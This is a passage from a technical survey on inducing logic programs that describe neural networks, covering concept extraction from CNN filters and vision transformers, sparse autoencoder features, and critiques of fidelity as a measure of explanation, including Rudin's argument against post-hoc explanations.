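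The program's global scope comes more from the labels than from the attributions. FOLD checks each candidate rule against labelled cases from the whole dataset, including those very different from the patient whose explanation suggested the rule. This check shows where an explanation stops applying, but only where the dataset contains cases and only using features that the filter has kept.

A rule learner can therefore correct for an irrelevant feature that the filter keeps much more easily than for a necessary one that it drops. It can ignore the irrelevant feature, and minimising program length favours this. It can't recover the necessary feature, and may use a correlated one instead, as with a narrow language bias. When there is no good substitute, some cases will have identical facts but different labels, and counting these before learning gives an upper limit on fidelity for the reduced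 data. It is safer to keep too many features than too few, as far as the search time allows.

A simple way to test whether the attributions are worth computing is to compare the fidelity of three programs of the same length on complete inputs. The first is learned from all the features, where that is feasible, the second from the features with the highest attributions, and the third from the same number of random features. None of the published tests of LIME-FOLD, SHAP-FOLD or LearnAD includes a program learned from random features.

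## Rules about hidden units and visual concepts

Feature attributions help a rule learner choose among features, but the features must be meaningful. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. A rule could compare one of them with a constant, as in "the red value in row 40, column 17 is above 120", but if the teapot in the image moves slightly to the left, that pixel may show the wallpaper. Raw text has the same problem: a rule about the fifth word stops working when someone adds a word at the beginning. The learner therefore needs predicates such as `spout` and `right_of`.

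A second model, such as an object detector, can supply the visual concepts. The rules then refer to parts that the detector recognises, even if the network does not. To stay closer to the network, researchers use *concept extraction*, which finds human-nameable properties in its internal activations.

Most of this work is on convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides small grids of weights, called *filters* or kernels, across an image. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly the filter responds at each place. Filters in later layers take the feature maps of earlier layers as input. In the last convolutional layer, some filters respond mainly to whole objects, such as beds.

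### Concepts chosen in advance

Rabold and colleagues start from a list of concepts and look for each one in the network. Their test case, the Picasso dataset, consists of pictures of faces. Half of them have the eyes, nose and mouth in the usual places, and the other half have them mixed up. For each concept the researchers took 500 pictures with the relevant pixels marked, and trained a linear detector on a layer's activations. It reports concept c at a position if

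v_c · v > t_c

where v lists the activations at and around that position, v_c is a list of learned weights and t_c is a threshold. A linear detector can do little more than add up activations, so if it works well, the layer must already contain the concept in an accessible form.

The middle of the area where the detector finds a nose becomes the nose's position, and simple geometry gives the relations. The nose is above the mouth, for example, if it is higher up and the horizontal distance between them is at most twice the vertical distance. Aleph then learned from 100 pictures, the 50 in each class about which the network was least certain. For VGG16, a common CNN, it found this rule:

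```
face(F) :- contains(F, A), isa(A, nose),
           contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth), top_of(A, B),
           contains(F, C), top_of(C, A).
```

The rule requires the nose to be above the mouth and something else to be above the nose. If the two eyes are interchangeable, the four parts can fill the four places in 12 ways, and only one of these, the normal face, satisfies the rule. The rules learned for three networks had a fidelity of 99.05 to 99.75 per cent on 1,998 pictures, so the worst disagreed with its network on 19.

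This is less impressive than it looks, because each network was more than 99 per cent accurate, so any correct definition of a normal face would agree with it on more than 99 per cent of the pictures. Someone who knew how Rabold and colleagues made the dataset could have written the rule without running a network. The detectors provide separate evidence that the activations contain the three concepts, but not that the networks use them. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may rely on other features, and suggest starting from a much longer list of concepts, since ILP is good at discarding irrelevant ones.

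Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, also choose the concepts in advance, but detect each one with a *mapping network*, a separate small network that takes the main network's activations as input and outputs whether the concept is present. A rule learner then induces a theory connecting the concepts to the main network's classes. On a synthetic task, the learned theories agreed with both the task's known rules and the network's predictions.

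A mapping network can find concepts that a linear detector would miss, but its success is weaker evidence that the main network computes them. For example, if two units in the main network record x1 and x2, a mapping network with its own hidden units can learn to output their exclusive-or even if the main network never computes it. The method also needs labelled examples for every concept. Trieu and Son (2026) point out in *xDNN(ASP)* that this labelling is the method's main drawback and usually requires an expert.

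### Concepts from the network's own filters

CoReX, which Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) describe in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as one concept, so it needs no list of concepts. It works out how much each filter matters to a classification by passing the network's output score backwards as *relevance*. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and receives 3 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get 6 and 2. The relevance that reaches the pixels forms a heat map.

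CoReX makes a separate heat map for each filter by setting the relevance of all other filters in that layer to zero. The map shows where in the image the filter found its evidence. A person can look at the images in which a filter has the most relevance and give it a name, such as "spout". CoReX drops filters with little relevance, draws an outline around the region for each of the others, and computes the directions and distances between the regions. Aleph then learns from these facts, with the network's classifications as labels. One rule for telling teapots from vases is:

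```
is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).
```

Under one rule, an image shows a teapot if the spout is to the right of the handle. `pos` means that the concept counts in favour of the class. Finzel and colleagues note that the rule holds only for teapots that face right, so a complete program needs other rules.

They tested CoReX on the Picasso faces, on photographs of women and men, on 161 teapots and 170 vases, and on microscope images of healthy and cancerous colon tissue. They also switched off filters in the networks to see whether the rules refer to filters that the networks need. First they switched off only the filters that CoReX had dropped as irrelevant, and then also the filters that appear in the rules:

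| Task | Fidelity | Filters in the rules | F1, irrelevant filters off | F1, rule filters off too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, training images | 0.986 | 44 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Picasso, new images | 0.998 | 31 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Women's faces, new images | 0.998 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Teapots | 0.997 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cancerous tissue, new images | 0.998 | 7 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The fidelity figures are not very informative. Finzel and colleagues appear to have measured fidelity on the same images Aleph learned from, and when Aleph can't cover an example with a rule, it adds that example to the program as a separate fact. Such a program fits the examples it learned from almost perfectly, even if its rules work badly on new ones.

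The masking results are more informative because they involve the network itself. The F1 score of 0.67 on new Picasso images is what a network would get by calling every picture a normal face, so the network probably lost nearly all its ability to tell the classes apart. But it still recognised every teapot with the rule filters switched off, so it can't have depended on those filters for teapots. Other filters may carry the same information.

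A control is also missing. The Picasso rules use 44 filters, and switching off 44 other relevant filters might have done as much damage.

Finzel and colleagues conclude that the spatial arrangement of concepts also contributes to the network's performance. Their experiment can't show this, because switching off a filter removes the concept along with all its relations, as in LIME-Aleph. They forbade certain concepts and relations in the rules, but left the network unchanged. When one rule relied on an artefact at the border of a photograph, they excluded the artefact, and Aleph found other rules that covered every earlier example except that photograph. The best evidence that a network uses relations comes from the design of the Picasso dataset. Both classes contain the same parts, so a network that separates them must respond to the arrangement in some way, though not necessarily by comparing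 the positions of nose and mouth.

### Filters as true-or-false statements

NeSyFOLD, by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), turns each filter into a predicate that is either true or false for a whole image. It works in four steps:

1. Run the trained CNN on all training images and summarise each feature map in the last convolutional layer by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
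2. For each filter, set a threshold of 0.6 times the average norm plus 0.7 times the standard deviation, and count the filter as active in an image if its norm is higher.
3. Give the resulting table of ones and zeros to FOLD-SE-M, a descendant of FOLD.
4. Name the filters that appear in the program.

A raw rule and its named version might look like this:

```
target(X,'2')        :- not 3(X), 54(X), not ab1(X).
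target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).
```

NeSyFOLD names each filter automatically. It takes the ten images with the highest norms for that filter and keeps only the regions where the filter responds. It then identifies what those regions show by comparing them with pictures in which people have marked every object. If the scores are 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, and the user allows a margin of 0.1, the filter gets the name `cabinets1_door1`.

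The program can replace the layers after the last convolution and classify images. The table compares it with the original CNN on indoor scenes and German traffic signs. "Conditions" is the total number of conditions in all rule bodies. The last two columns are for CNNs retrained with Elite BackProp, which makes each class depend on only a few filters.

| Data | CNN accuracy | Program accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions | Fidelity, retrained | Conditions, retrained |
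|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scenes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 28 | 0.93 | 12 |
| 3 scenes | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 49 | 0.87 | 16 |
| 5 scenes | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 131 | 0.70 | 30 |
| 10 scenes | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 131 | 0.49 | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 418 | 0.85 | 99 |

With two classes, the program describes the CNN fairly well, but with ten scenes its predictions differ from the CNN's on more than half of the images. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to thresholding, which loses more information as the number of classes grows. The number of classes can't be the only cause, since the program for 43 traffic signs agrees with its CNN far more often than the one for ten scenes. The researchers point out that signs have clearer edges. For the ten scenes, the rule learner was also trained only on the tenth of the images on which the CNN was most confident,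 so it had little chance to learn how the CNN treats difficult cases.

Retraining shortens the programs by half or more without reducing fidelity. But these programs describe the retrained network, so retraining doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

NeSyFOLD does better than its forerunner, *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020), which extracts rules with an algorithm similar to a decision tree. Averaged over the datasets, NeSyFOLD without retraining had a fidelity of 0.78 with 120 conditions, while ERIC had a fidelity of 0.70 with 211 conditions. Townsend and colleagues also approximated several layers in a row and found that they lost more information with each layer they added.

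In one follow-up, Padalkar and Gupta (2023) group similar filters before thresholding, so that one predicate stands for a whole group. In another, *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) train the filters to produce outputs that are already nearly binary. This cut program size by 53 per cent on average and brought the programs' accuracy to within about 3 per cent of the CNN's.

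### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers. They cut an image into patches and combine information across all of them, so they have no filters that each detect one local pattern. *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) adapts NeSyFOLD to these models. Its system, NeSyViT, replaces the transformer's final layer with 128 new units and trains the model to produce similar activations for images of the same class, push each activation close to 0 or 1, and keep most close to 0. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from the rounded activations.

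The programs were 98 per cent accurate on average, compared with 92.9 per cent for the ordinary transformer. On the ten scenes the difference was 94 to 76. The programs are also very short. This one sorts bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens with an accuracy of 99 per cent:

```
target(X,'bedroom')  :- bed1(X).
target(X,'bathroom') :-
    not water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1(X).
target(X,'kitchen')  :- refrigerator2(X).
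```

The interpreter tries the rules from the top and stops at the first one that applies. The second rule therefore classifies an image as a bathroom if the bed unit and the unit with the long name are both inactive.

The program for three classes has three rules, each with a single condition, and the program for the 43 traffic signs has 43 rules. This is probably because training uses the class labels to pull images of the same class together and encourages each unit to respond to one class. A unit trained this way may detect bedrooms rather than beds. If so, the rule "it is a bedroom if `bed1` is active" only repeats the network's decision without explaining it.

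Padalkar and Gupta don't report how often the program agrees with the original transformer. They present the program as a new decision layer, and it describes exactly how the modified model gets from the 128 units to a class. The gain in accuracy may come from the new training goals rather than the rules. Training an ordinary final layer on the same 128 units would test this.

### An answer set program for every layer

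NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT describe only the last step, from hidden units to classes. Trieu and Son's xDNN(ASP) goes through all the layers, starting from the output. At each step it uses C5.0, a decision-tree learner, to predict something about one layer from the activations of the layer below.

They illustrate it with a small network for exclusive-or, which has two inputs, four units in the first hidden layer and two in the second. These are the activations that matter:

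| Inputs | Layer 1, unit 1 | Layer 2, unit 0 | Layer 2, unit 1 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.22 | −0.44 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.75 | −0.23 | −0.63 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.92 | −0.37 | 0.69 | 0 |

C5.0 first looks for a way to predict the class from the second hidden layer, and finds that the class is 0 if unit 0 is at most −0.37. This condition becomes the next thing to predict. In the first hidden layer, C5.0 finds that the condition holds if unit 1 is at most 0.22 or above 0.75. Finally, it predicts those two conditions from the inputs. With shorter names for the predicates, the program is:

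```
class(0) :- low_2_0.
class(1) :- not low_2_0.
low_2_0  :- low_1_1.
low_2_0  :- high_1_1.
low_1_1  :- input(0,A), A <= 0, input(1,B), B <= 0.
high_1_1 :- input(0,A), A > 0,  input(1,B), B > 0.
```

The program computes exclusive-or correctly, and it also appears to show how the network does it.

The second impression is doubtful, because xDNN(ASP) never uses the weights. In the table, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) belong to different classes, but their activations differ by only 0.14 on unit 0 of the second layer, compared with 1.32 on unit 1. The output unit receives both activations, so it may well separate these two cases mainly by unit 1, which the program doesn't mention. C5.0 chose unit 0 because a single threshold on it classifies all four cases correctly. The method is decompositional, in the old terminology, because it uses the hidden layers, but each step only imitates the units'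 observed behaviour.

Trieu and Son tested the method on two synthetic datasets of 1,000 cases with ten features each. In the first, the class is the exclusive-or of two rounded features. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was 96.3 per cent accurate, and its program 94 per cent. In the second, the class depends on three features, and the best program was 83.4 per cent accurate, compared with 91.9 for its network. Ordinary decision trees learned from the data were 84.4 per cent accurate on the first dataset and 52.3 per cent on the second, so the network evidently helps the rule learner find patterns it would otherwise miss.

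These figures are accuracies on the true classes. Trieu and Son define fidelity as the program's accuracy divided by the network's, not as the share of cases on which the two agree. With accuracies of 94 and 96.3 per cent, the program and the network could agree on anywhere from 90.3 to 97.7 per cent of cases. In the second experiment the range is 75.3 to 91.5 per cent. The printed algorithm also trains the first C5.0 step on the true classes instead of the network's outputs, so the program has little chance to learn the network's mistakes.

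The output is an answer set program, but the method differs from ILP in important ways. C5.0 compares single numbers with thresholds, so it can't learn relations between parts or use background knowledge. It also builds the program one step at a time, without looking for the best program overall. The result grows in proportion to the network, and Trieu and Son concede that a large one may be hard to inspect. They suggest using it for analysis instead. For example, they counted how often each hidden unit occurs in the program and found that few of the 128 units matter. A new network with only ten hidden units was just as accurate. (This shows that ten units are enough for the task, but since they trained the small network afresh, it doesn't show that the program had identified the right ones.)

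Rules about hidden units can also be proved. Prophecy, a tool by Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), uses decision trees to find patterns of activation that imply a certain output. It then uses a solver to search for an input that fits the pattern but produces a different output. If the solver shows that no such input exists within the range of the examples, the rule is proved for that range. If the solver finds one or runs out of time, Prophecy repeats the search with a smaller range, down to a single example if necessary.

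For a network that classifies handwritten digits, one rule about a layer of 32 units implies the digit 2. On new images it was right in 94.7 per cent of the cases where it applied, but it covered only 18 per cent of the images it was meant to describe. A rule for the digit 5 covered 78 per cent and was always right, but it refers to the last layer, which has ten units, apparently one for each digit. It requires unit 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits for the others. The rule therefore describes what any such network does, which is to output 5 when its score for 5 is high and its other scores are not.

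### Units with several meanings

A label such as `bed` is only appropriate if the unit responds to beds and little else. Many units are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One reason is that a network may have more useful patterns to track than units, so it spreads each pattern over several units and uses each unit for several patterns. A filter can respond to two different things even though its weights stay the same, so fixed weights don't justify CoReX's assumption that a filter encodes the same concept in every image.

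Suppose a filter responds to both beds and grand pianos, and the training images show bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens. None of them contains a piano, so the filter gets the name `bed`, and the rule "it is a bedroom if there is a bed" works very well. Given a picture of a concert hall with a grand piano, the program would derive `bed` and conclude that it is a bedroom. The network might make the same mistake, in which case the program predicts the network's output correctly but its explanation is false.

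Fidelity can't reveal a wrong label, because the program's output depends only on the filters' activations. Swapping the names `bed` and `bathtub` throughout a program would leave its fidelity unchanged. Similarly, *neurosymbolic* models that learn their own predicates often reach high accuracy with predicates that mix unrelated concepts, according to *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023). For example, suppose a network learns to recognise images of 0 and 1 but is trained only on the exclusive-or of each pair. If it mistakes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0, its exclusive-or answers are still all correct.

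Padalkar and colleagues checked their labels on images that the program classified correctly. They looked at the regions where the active filters responded and counted a label as correct if at least one of the objects it named was visible. This test favours vague labels, since `cabinets1_door1` is right whenever either object appears. As expected, scores rose as the researchers allowed more objects per label. For NeSyViT, Padalkar and Gupta admit that some labels are misleading. In the program for bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, the unit for beds responds consistently to beds, but the other two respond to mixtures of things. In their survey of neurosymbolic methods, Delvecchio and colleagues add that NeSyFOLD doesn't label exception predicates such as `ab1`, so readers have to work out their meaning from the rules that define them.

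NeSyFOLD makes labelling errors more likely because it bases a predicate's label on the ten images with the strongest responses, although the predicate is true of many more. If a filter's norm has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the threshold is 0.6 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 8.8, which is below average. With a bell-shaped distribution, the filter then counts as active in about 62 per cent of all images. It may be responding to something quite different in the top ten than in the other images where it is active.

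Thresholding also discards information that the network uses. Suppose a network classifies an image as a bedroom if the norms of its bed filter and its lamp filter add up to more than 10. The norms are 9 and 2 in one image, and 6 and 3 in another. If both thresholds are 5, the two images have the same facts, with `bed` true and `lamp` false, so no program that uses only these facts can match the network on both. The norm also doesn't depend on where in the image a filter responds. NeSyFOLD can therefore learn that a teapot has a spout and a handle, but not that the spout is to the right of the handle, which CoReX can learn.

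### Sparse features and language models

The main current approach to polysemantic units is to stop treating single units as concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many more *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. If x is the list of activations, it looks for directions dᵢ and strengths fᵢ, none of them negative, such that

x ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ

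and it keeps most of the fᵢ at zero by adding a penalty, typically proportional to their sum, to the error of the approximation. Each feature is then a direction across many units, and with luck it has one meaning. Padalkar and Gupta took the idea of sparsity for NeSyViT from these autoencoders, but their 128 units don't have to reconstruct the activations. The units need to retain only what separates the classes.

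The features still need names. In *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), a language model is given examples of text that activate a feature and proposes a label, preferably of two to six words, with a confidence rating. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAEVerbalizer* that labels inferred from such examples are superficial. They insert a feature's direction into a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to describe the feature. The method also works for features that were not in its training data.

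Other researchers test whether features match their apparent meaning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests features that seem to represent reasoning, in part by inserting individual tokens (words or parts of words) into unrelated text to see whether the tokens alone activate the features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) checks how reliably a feature activates on new text similar to its known examples, and finds that many features with a clear meaning often fail to activate on such text.

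Such failures would be a particular problem for logic programs with negation as failure. If a feature is accurately labeled "bed" but misses a third of all beds, the condition `not bed(X)` holds for the images it misses, and a rule with that condition can fire when it shouldn't.

Nobody seems to have induced a logic program over a language model's features yet. A survey from July 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, covers both sparse features and symbolic reasoning, and its examples of rule extraction are CNNs and vision transformers. The closest work on language models is *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), which describes features of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, by rules about tokens. Most of them connect an earlier token and the current one with a likely next token. For example, a Canadian city followed later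 by "speaks" makes "English" more likely. There are also rules for exceptions, such as that "English" does not become more likely if the city is Montreal. In a logic program this would be a default with an exception:

```
next(english) :- city(C), canadian(C), current(speaks), not ab(C).
ab(montreal).
```

But the researchers extract their rules from the model's attention layers, without a logic-program learner. It takes around 100 of the simpler rules to describe many of the features well, and a learner that can define general predicates such as `canadian` might shorten these lists of rules considerably.

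ILP would also suit language models because their features activate at particular positions in a text. A learner could look for relations between these features, such as "a negation comes before the verb", much as CoReX does with regions of an image. It would be sensible to start with a decision that has few outcomes, such as whether a model refuses a request, because a program for the next token would have to choose among tens of thousands of classes.

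## Whether agreement with the network amounts to explanation

Most of the evidence that learned programs explain a network is their fidelity, or how often their outputs match the network's. But fidelity can't reveal whether a unit has been given the wrong name. How strongly it supports a program depends on the test inputs and on how many other programs would have scored just as well.

### Baselines for a fidelity figure

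Suppose a network rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, and a learned program agrees with it on 800 of the rejections and 90 of the 100 acceptances. We can compare this program with two that use no information about the applicants: one that rejects everybody and one that rejects a random 90 per cent.

Raw agreement is the share of all applicants on whom program and network agree. *Balanced agreement* is the average of the shares within each of the network's classes. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by luck:

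κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Here p is the raw agreement, and q is the agreement we would expect by chance if the program gave each class as often as it does now, but regardless of the applicant. The learned program rejects 810 applicants and accepts 190, so q = 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.748, and κ = (0.89 − 0.748) / 0.252 = 0.56.

| Program | Raw agreement | Balanced agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
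| Rejects everybody | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rejects a random 90 per cent | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Learned program | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

The program that rejects everybody scores highest on raw agreement. The learned program is far ahead on the other two measures, but they do not show that the network rejects 100 of the 190 applicants this program accepts. The program's acceptances are therefore wrong more often than right as predictions of the network's decisions. Reporting all four counts would reveal this.

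All of these measures are averages over the test inputs. Suppose a program agrees with a network on 99 per cent of clear-cut applicants and 60 per cent of borderline ones. If a tenth of the test applicants are borderline, its fidelity is 95 per cent. If the bank then starts to settle most of the clear-cut cases without the network, so that half of the remaining applicants are borderline, fidelity drops to about 80 per cent, even though neither the program nor the network has changed.

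### What a close copy can leave out

*Faithful to What?* compares three models of the same data: a neural network, a linear model trained on the true values, and a linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs. The *linearity score* measures the fidelity of the surrogate g to the network f:

λ(f) = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

A score of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the network's average output. R² measures a model's fit to the true values in the same way.

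On the medical insurance data, the surrogate's linearity score was 0.92. The network's R² was 0.87, the ordinary linear model's was 0.78, and the surrogate's was 0.67. The surrogate therefore copies most of the network's behaviour, but because it is linear, it can't copy the curves and interactions between features that make the network better than a linear model.

The figure of 0.67 is surprisingly low. The network misses 13 per cent of the variation in costs, and the surrogate's departures from the network amount to about another 7 per cent. If the two errors were unrelated, the surrogate's R² would be about 0.80, close to that of the ordinary linear model. For it to drop to 0.67, the errors must reinforce each other, which may be peculiar to this network or to how the data were split into training and test sets.

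A logic program can fail in the same way. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 cases correctly and a simple readable model classifies 850 correctly. A program with 95 per cent fidelity can differ from the network on 50 cases that the network gets right. The program is then no more accurate than the readable model, and it omits whatever justified using a network.

Fidelity is also a poor guide to how the network and its surrogate will compare on unfamiliar data. *Faithful to What?* describes a network trained on California house prices, using only the middle 80 per cent of incomes. For the poorest tenth, the linearity score fell from about 0.65 to 0.29, which at least gives a warning. For the richest tenth, the score stayed at about 0.65, but the surrogate became more accurate than the network. The network's typical error rose from 0.52 in the middle range to 0.93 among the richest, while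 the surrogate's rose from 0.72 to 0.84.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly accurate network and a perfectly faithful program would not together explain how the world works. Accuracy compares the network's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the program with the network, but neither comparison involves the mechanism behind the outcomes. A perfect predictor of loan defaults might rely on the applicant's phone model, and a faithful program would correctly show this, even though the phone does not cause the default. Oh and Jin accept that such a program can suggest hypotheses, but only independent evidence can support them.

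### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to approximate explanations wherever decisions seriously affect people, as in courts and hospitals. Her argument has these steps:

1. What researchers call an explanation is usually a separate model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour.
2. If it always agreed with the black box, it could replace the black box, which would then be unnecessary.
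3. If it doesn't always agree, it is wrong for some inputs. With 90 per cent agreement, it is wrong for one input in ten.
4. People can't know which inputs those are, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.
5. For most such decisions, a readable model can be about as accurate as a black box.
6. People should therefore use a readable model from the start.

Rudin's main evidence for the fifth step is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but she reports that three rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent.

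The second step is correct if the program that matches the network is short. A program that matches everywhere can still be too long to read, like the 551 loan rules. Even when the program is short, people may have needed the network to find it, as Trieu and Son's comparison with ordinary decision trees suggests.

The fourth step is too strong. Anyone who can run the network can compare its output with the program's for each applicant and set aside the cases where they differ, though someone who only receives a printed set of rules can't. People can also have good reasons, such as a long record of correct predictions, to trust a model that nobody can explain.

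However, comparing outputs doesn't catch every wrong explanation. Under the two loan rules, a larger balance alone would not get John the loan. But the network would accept him with a balance of $64,200, because 64,200 + 200 × 599 equals the required 184,000. The program correctly predicts John's rejection, but he would draw the wrong conclusion from it about what to do next.

Rudin addresses her conclusion to whoever chooses the model. A regulator, a journalist or a rejected applicant can't replace a bank's network, and often can only send it inputs. Without an approximate program, they may have no description of the network. This justifies making the program, but auditors still have to allow for its errors before they accuse the bank.

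The fifth step applies mainly to data with meaningful features, such as criminal records. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* accepts Rudin's preference for readable models, but adds that complex models often predict better and that single decision trees rarely compete with them on difficult tasks. The gap in accuracy can be wide for images, as it was for NeSyFOLD's program on ten kinds of indoor scene. Rudin thinks designers can build some readability into image models without losing accuracy. Where they can't, a partial description of the accurate model may be useful.

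The third and fourth steps are much weaker if the program comes with a statement of where it fails. In *ReasonX*, for example, each branch of a surrogate tree has its own fidelity. For the loan program, suppose that 500 of the 1,000 applicants pass both tests, 300 fail both, and 200 fail just one. Arithmetic shows that the program and the network always agree about applicants who pass both tests or fail both. All 60 disagreements therefore concern the 200 who fail just one, and the agreement rate for that group is 70 per cent. Someone who knows this can use the program to predict the decisions for the other 800 applicants and run the network for these 200.

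Some philosophers defend approximate explanations more generally. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them to scientific models, which help us understand things despite deliberate simplifications. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, add that we rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. The comparison with science is fair up to a point, but a physicist who ignores friction usually knows when it matters, and a surrogate needs a similar account of its limits.

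### Different programs that fit equally well

Take three yes-or-no features, which have eight combinations. Someone runs a network on six of them:

| Low balance | Low score | Recent default | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Accept |
| No | No | Yes | Accept |
| No | Yes | No | Accept |
| No | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Yes | No | No | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reject |

Each of these one-line programs fits all six answers:

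```
reject :- low_balance, low_score.

reject :- low_balance, recent_default.
```

The two programs have the same length and no shorter program fits, so ILASP could return either. They disagree about the two combinations missing from the table, in which an applicant has a low balance and just one of the other two problems. Running the network on either combination would rule out one of the programs. But with 20 yes-or-no features there are over a million combinations, and a sample of 1,000 covers less than 0.1 per cent of them.

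The language bias often determines which program is chosen. If the bank leaves `recent_default` out of the declarations, only the program about credit scores remains, even if the network responds to defaults. That program fits perfectly, and its reader sees no sign of the alternative.

For the same reason, a program that doesn't mention a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnic group, does not show that the network ignores it. The preference for short programs can also remove such an attribute. Suppose a network rejects all women under 25, and the sample contains two whom it would have accepted had they been men. The rule `reject :- female, under_25` adds three atoms and corrects two errors. With a penalty of 1 per atom and 1 per error, the learner gets a better score by leaving the rule out.

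A more reliable test is to change only the attribute in each application and run the network again. One changed decision proves that the network uses the attribute. If no decision changes, the network probably doesn't use it directly for applicants like these, but may still use a correlated feature, such as the postcode, instead.

A surrogate model can also use a feature that the original model doesn't. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS and found that race helped to predict them, even after accounting for age and criminal history. It concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS appears not to be linear, and that race is correlated with both age and criminal history. A linear surrogate may therefore use race to approximate a nonlinear effect of those two variables. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions"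 rather than explanations.

It helps to look at all the programs that score almost as well as the best one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes algorithms that list every small decision tree whose error is within a chosen margin of the minimum. We could run one of these algorithms on a network's labels. If a feature appears in every tree on the list, the learner did not choose it arbitrarily, although its presence may still depend on which features the language bias allows.

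### Exact surrogates and abductive explanations

A surrogate that matches a model on every possible input has perfect fidelity, so its fidelity doesn't need to be estimated. In 2020 Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer introduced *born-again trees*, which match forests of decision trees in this way. Their algorithm uses the regions into which the forest divides the input space to find the smallest single tree that gives the same output as the forest everywhere. Anything true of this tree's outputs is also true of the forest's.

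Finding the smallest tree that exactly matches a forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard. Exact trees are also often large, and even the smallest one may be too large to read.

Researchers can reduce both drawbacks by requiring the program to match the network only on plausible inputs, such as those that resemble the real data. This restriction makes sense for a bank, which doesn't need to explain how its model would treat a 19-year-old with two million dollars.

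A related method for shrinking decision forests finds a smaller forest that matches the original on a list of inputs, then uses a solver to search for any other input on which the two differ. It adds any such input to the list and repeats both steps until the solver establishes that none exists, so the final forest matches the original on every input. A rule learner could use the same loop with a network small enough for the solver to handle.

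An *abductive explanation* of a single decision is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take, and from which no value could be left out. For an applicant with $10,000 and a score of 500, the balance alone guarantees rejection, because even the highest possible score, 850, would bring the total to only 180,000. John's balance of $40,000 doesn't guarantee his rejection, because a score of 850 would bring his total to 210,000. His score doesn't guarantee it either, since a large enough balance can offset any score, so his abductive explanation contains both values.

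An algorithm can compute such an explanation by starting with all the features and trying to remove each in turn. After each removal, a solver checks whether the output could change. If it could, the algorithm puts the feature back. Five features take only five checks, but a single check can be slow for a large network, and the solver needs access to the network's weights. Finding the smallest possible explanation is harder still. The guarantee that the output cannot change also covers combinations of values that never occur, so an explanation can contain features that make no difference to any realistic applicant.

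### Guarantees from random samples

Sampling gives a weaker guarantee, but it works for any model that we can run. Suppose a program disagrees with a network on more than a share ε of inputs. It then passes n random tests without a single disagreement with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). This probability is at most δ if

n = (1/ε) · ln(1/δ)

Setting both ε and δ to 0.05 gives n = 60, so if a finished program agrees with the network on each of 60 fresh random inputs, we can be 95 per cent confident that it agrees on at least 95 per cent of inputs from the same distribution.

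People who correct the program after a failed test and then test it again get another chance to pass by luck. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026), which is about networks that accept or reject sequences of symbols, allows for this by using more inputs each time. Test number i takes

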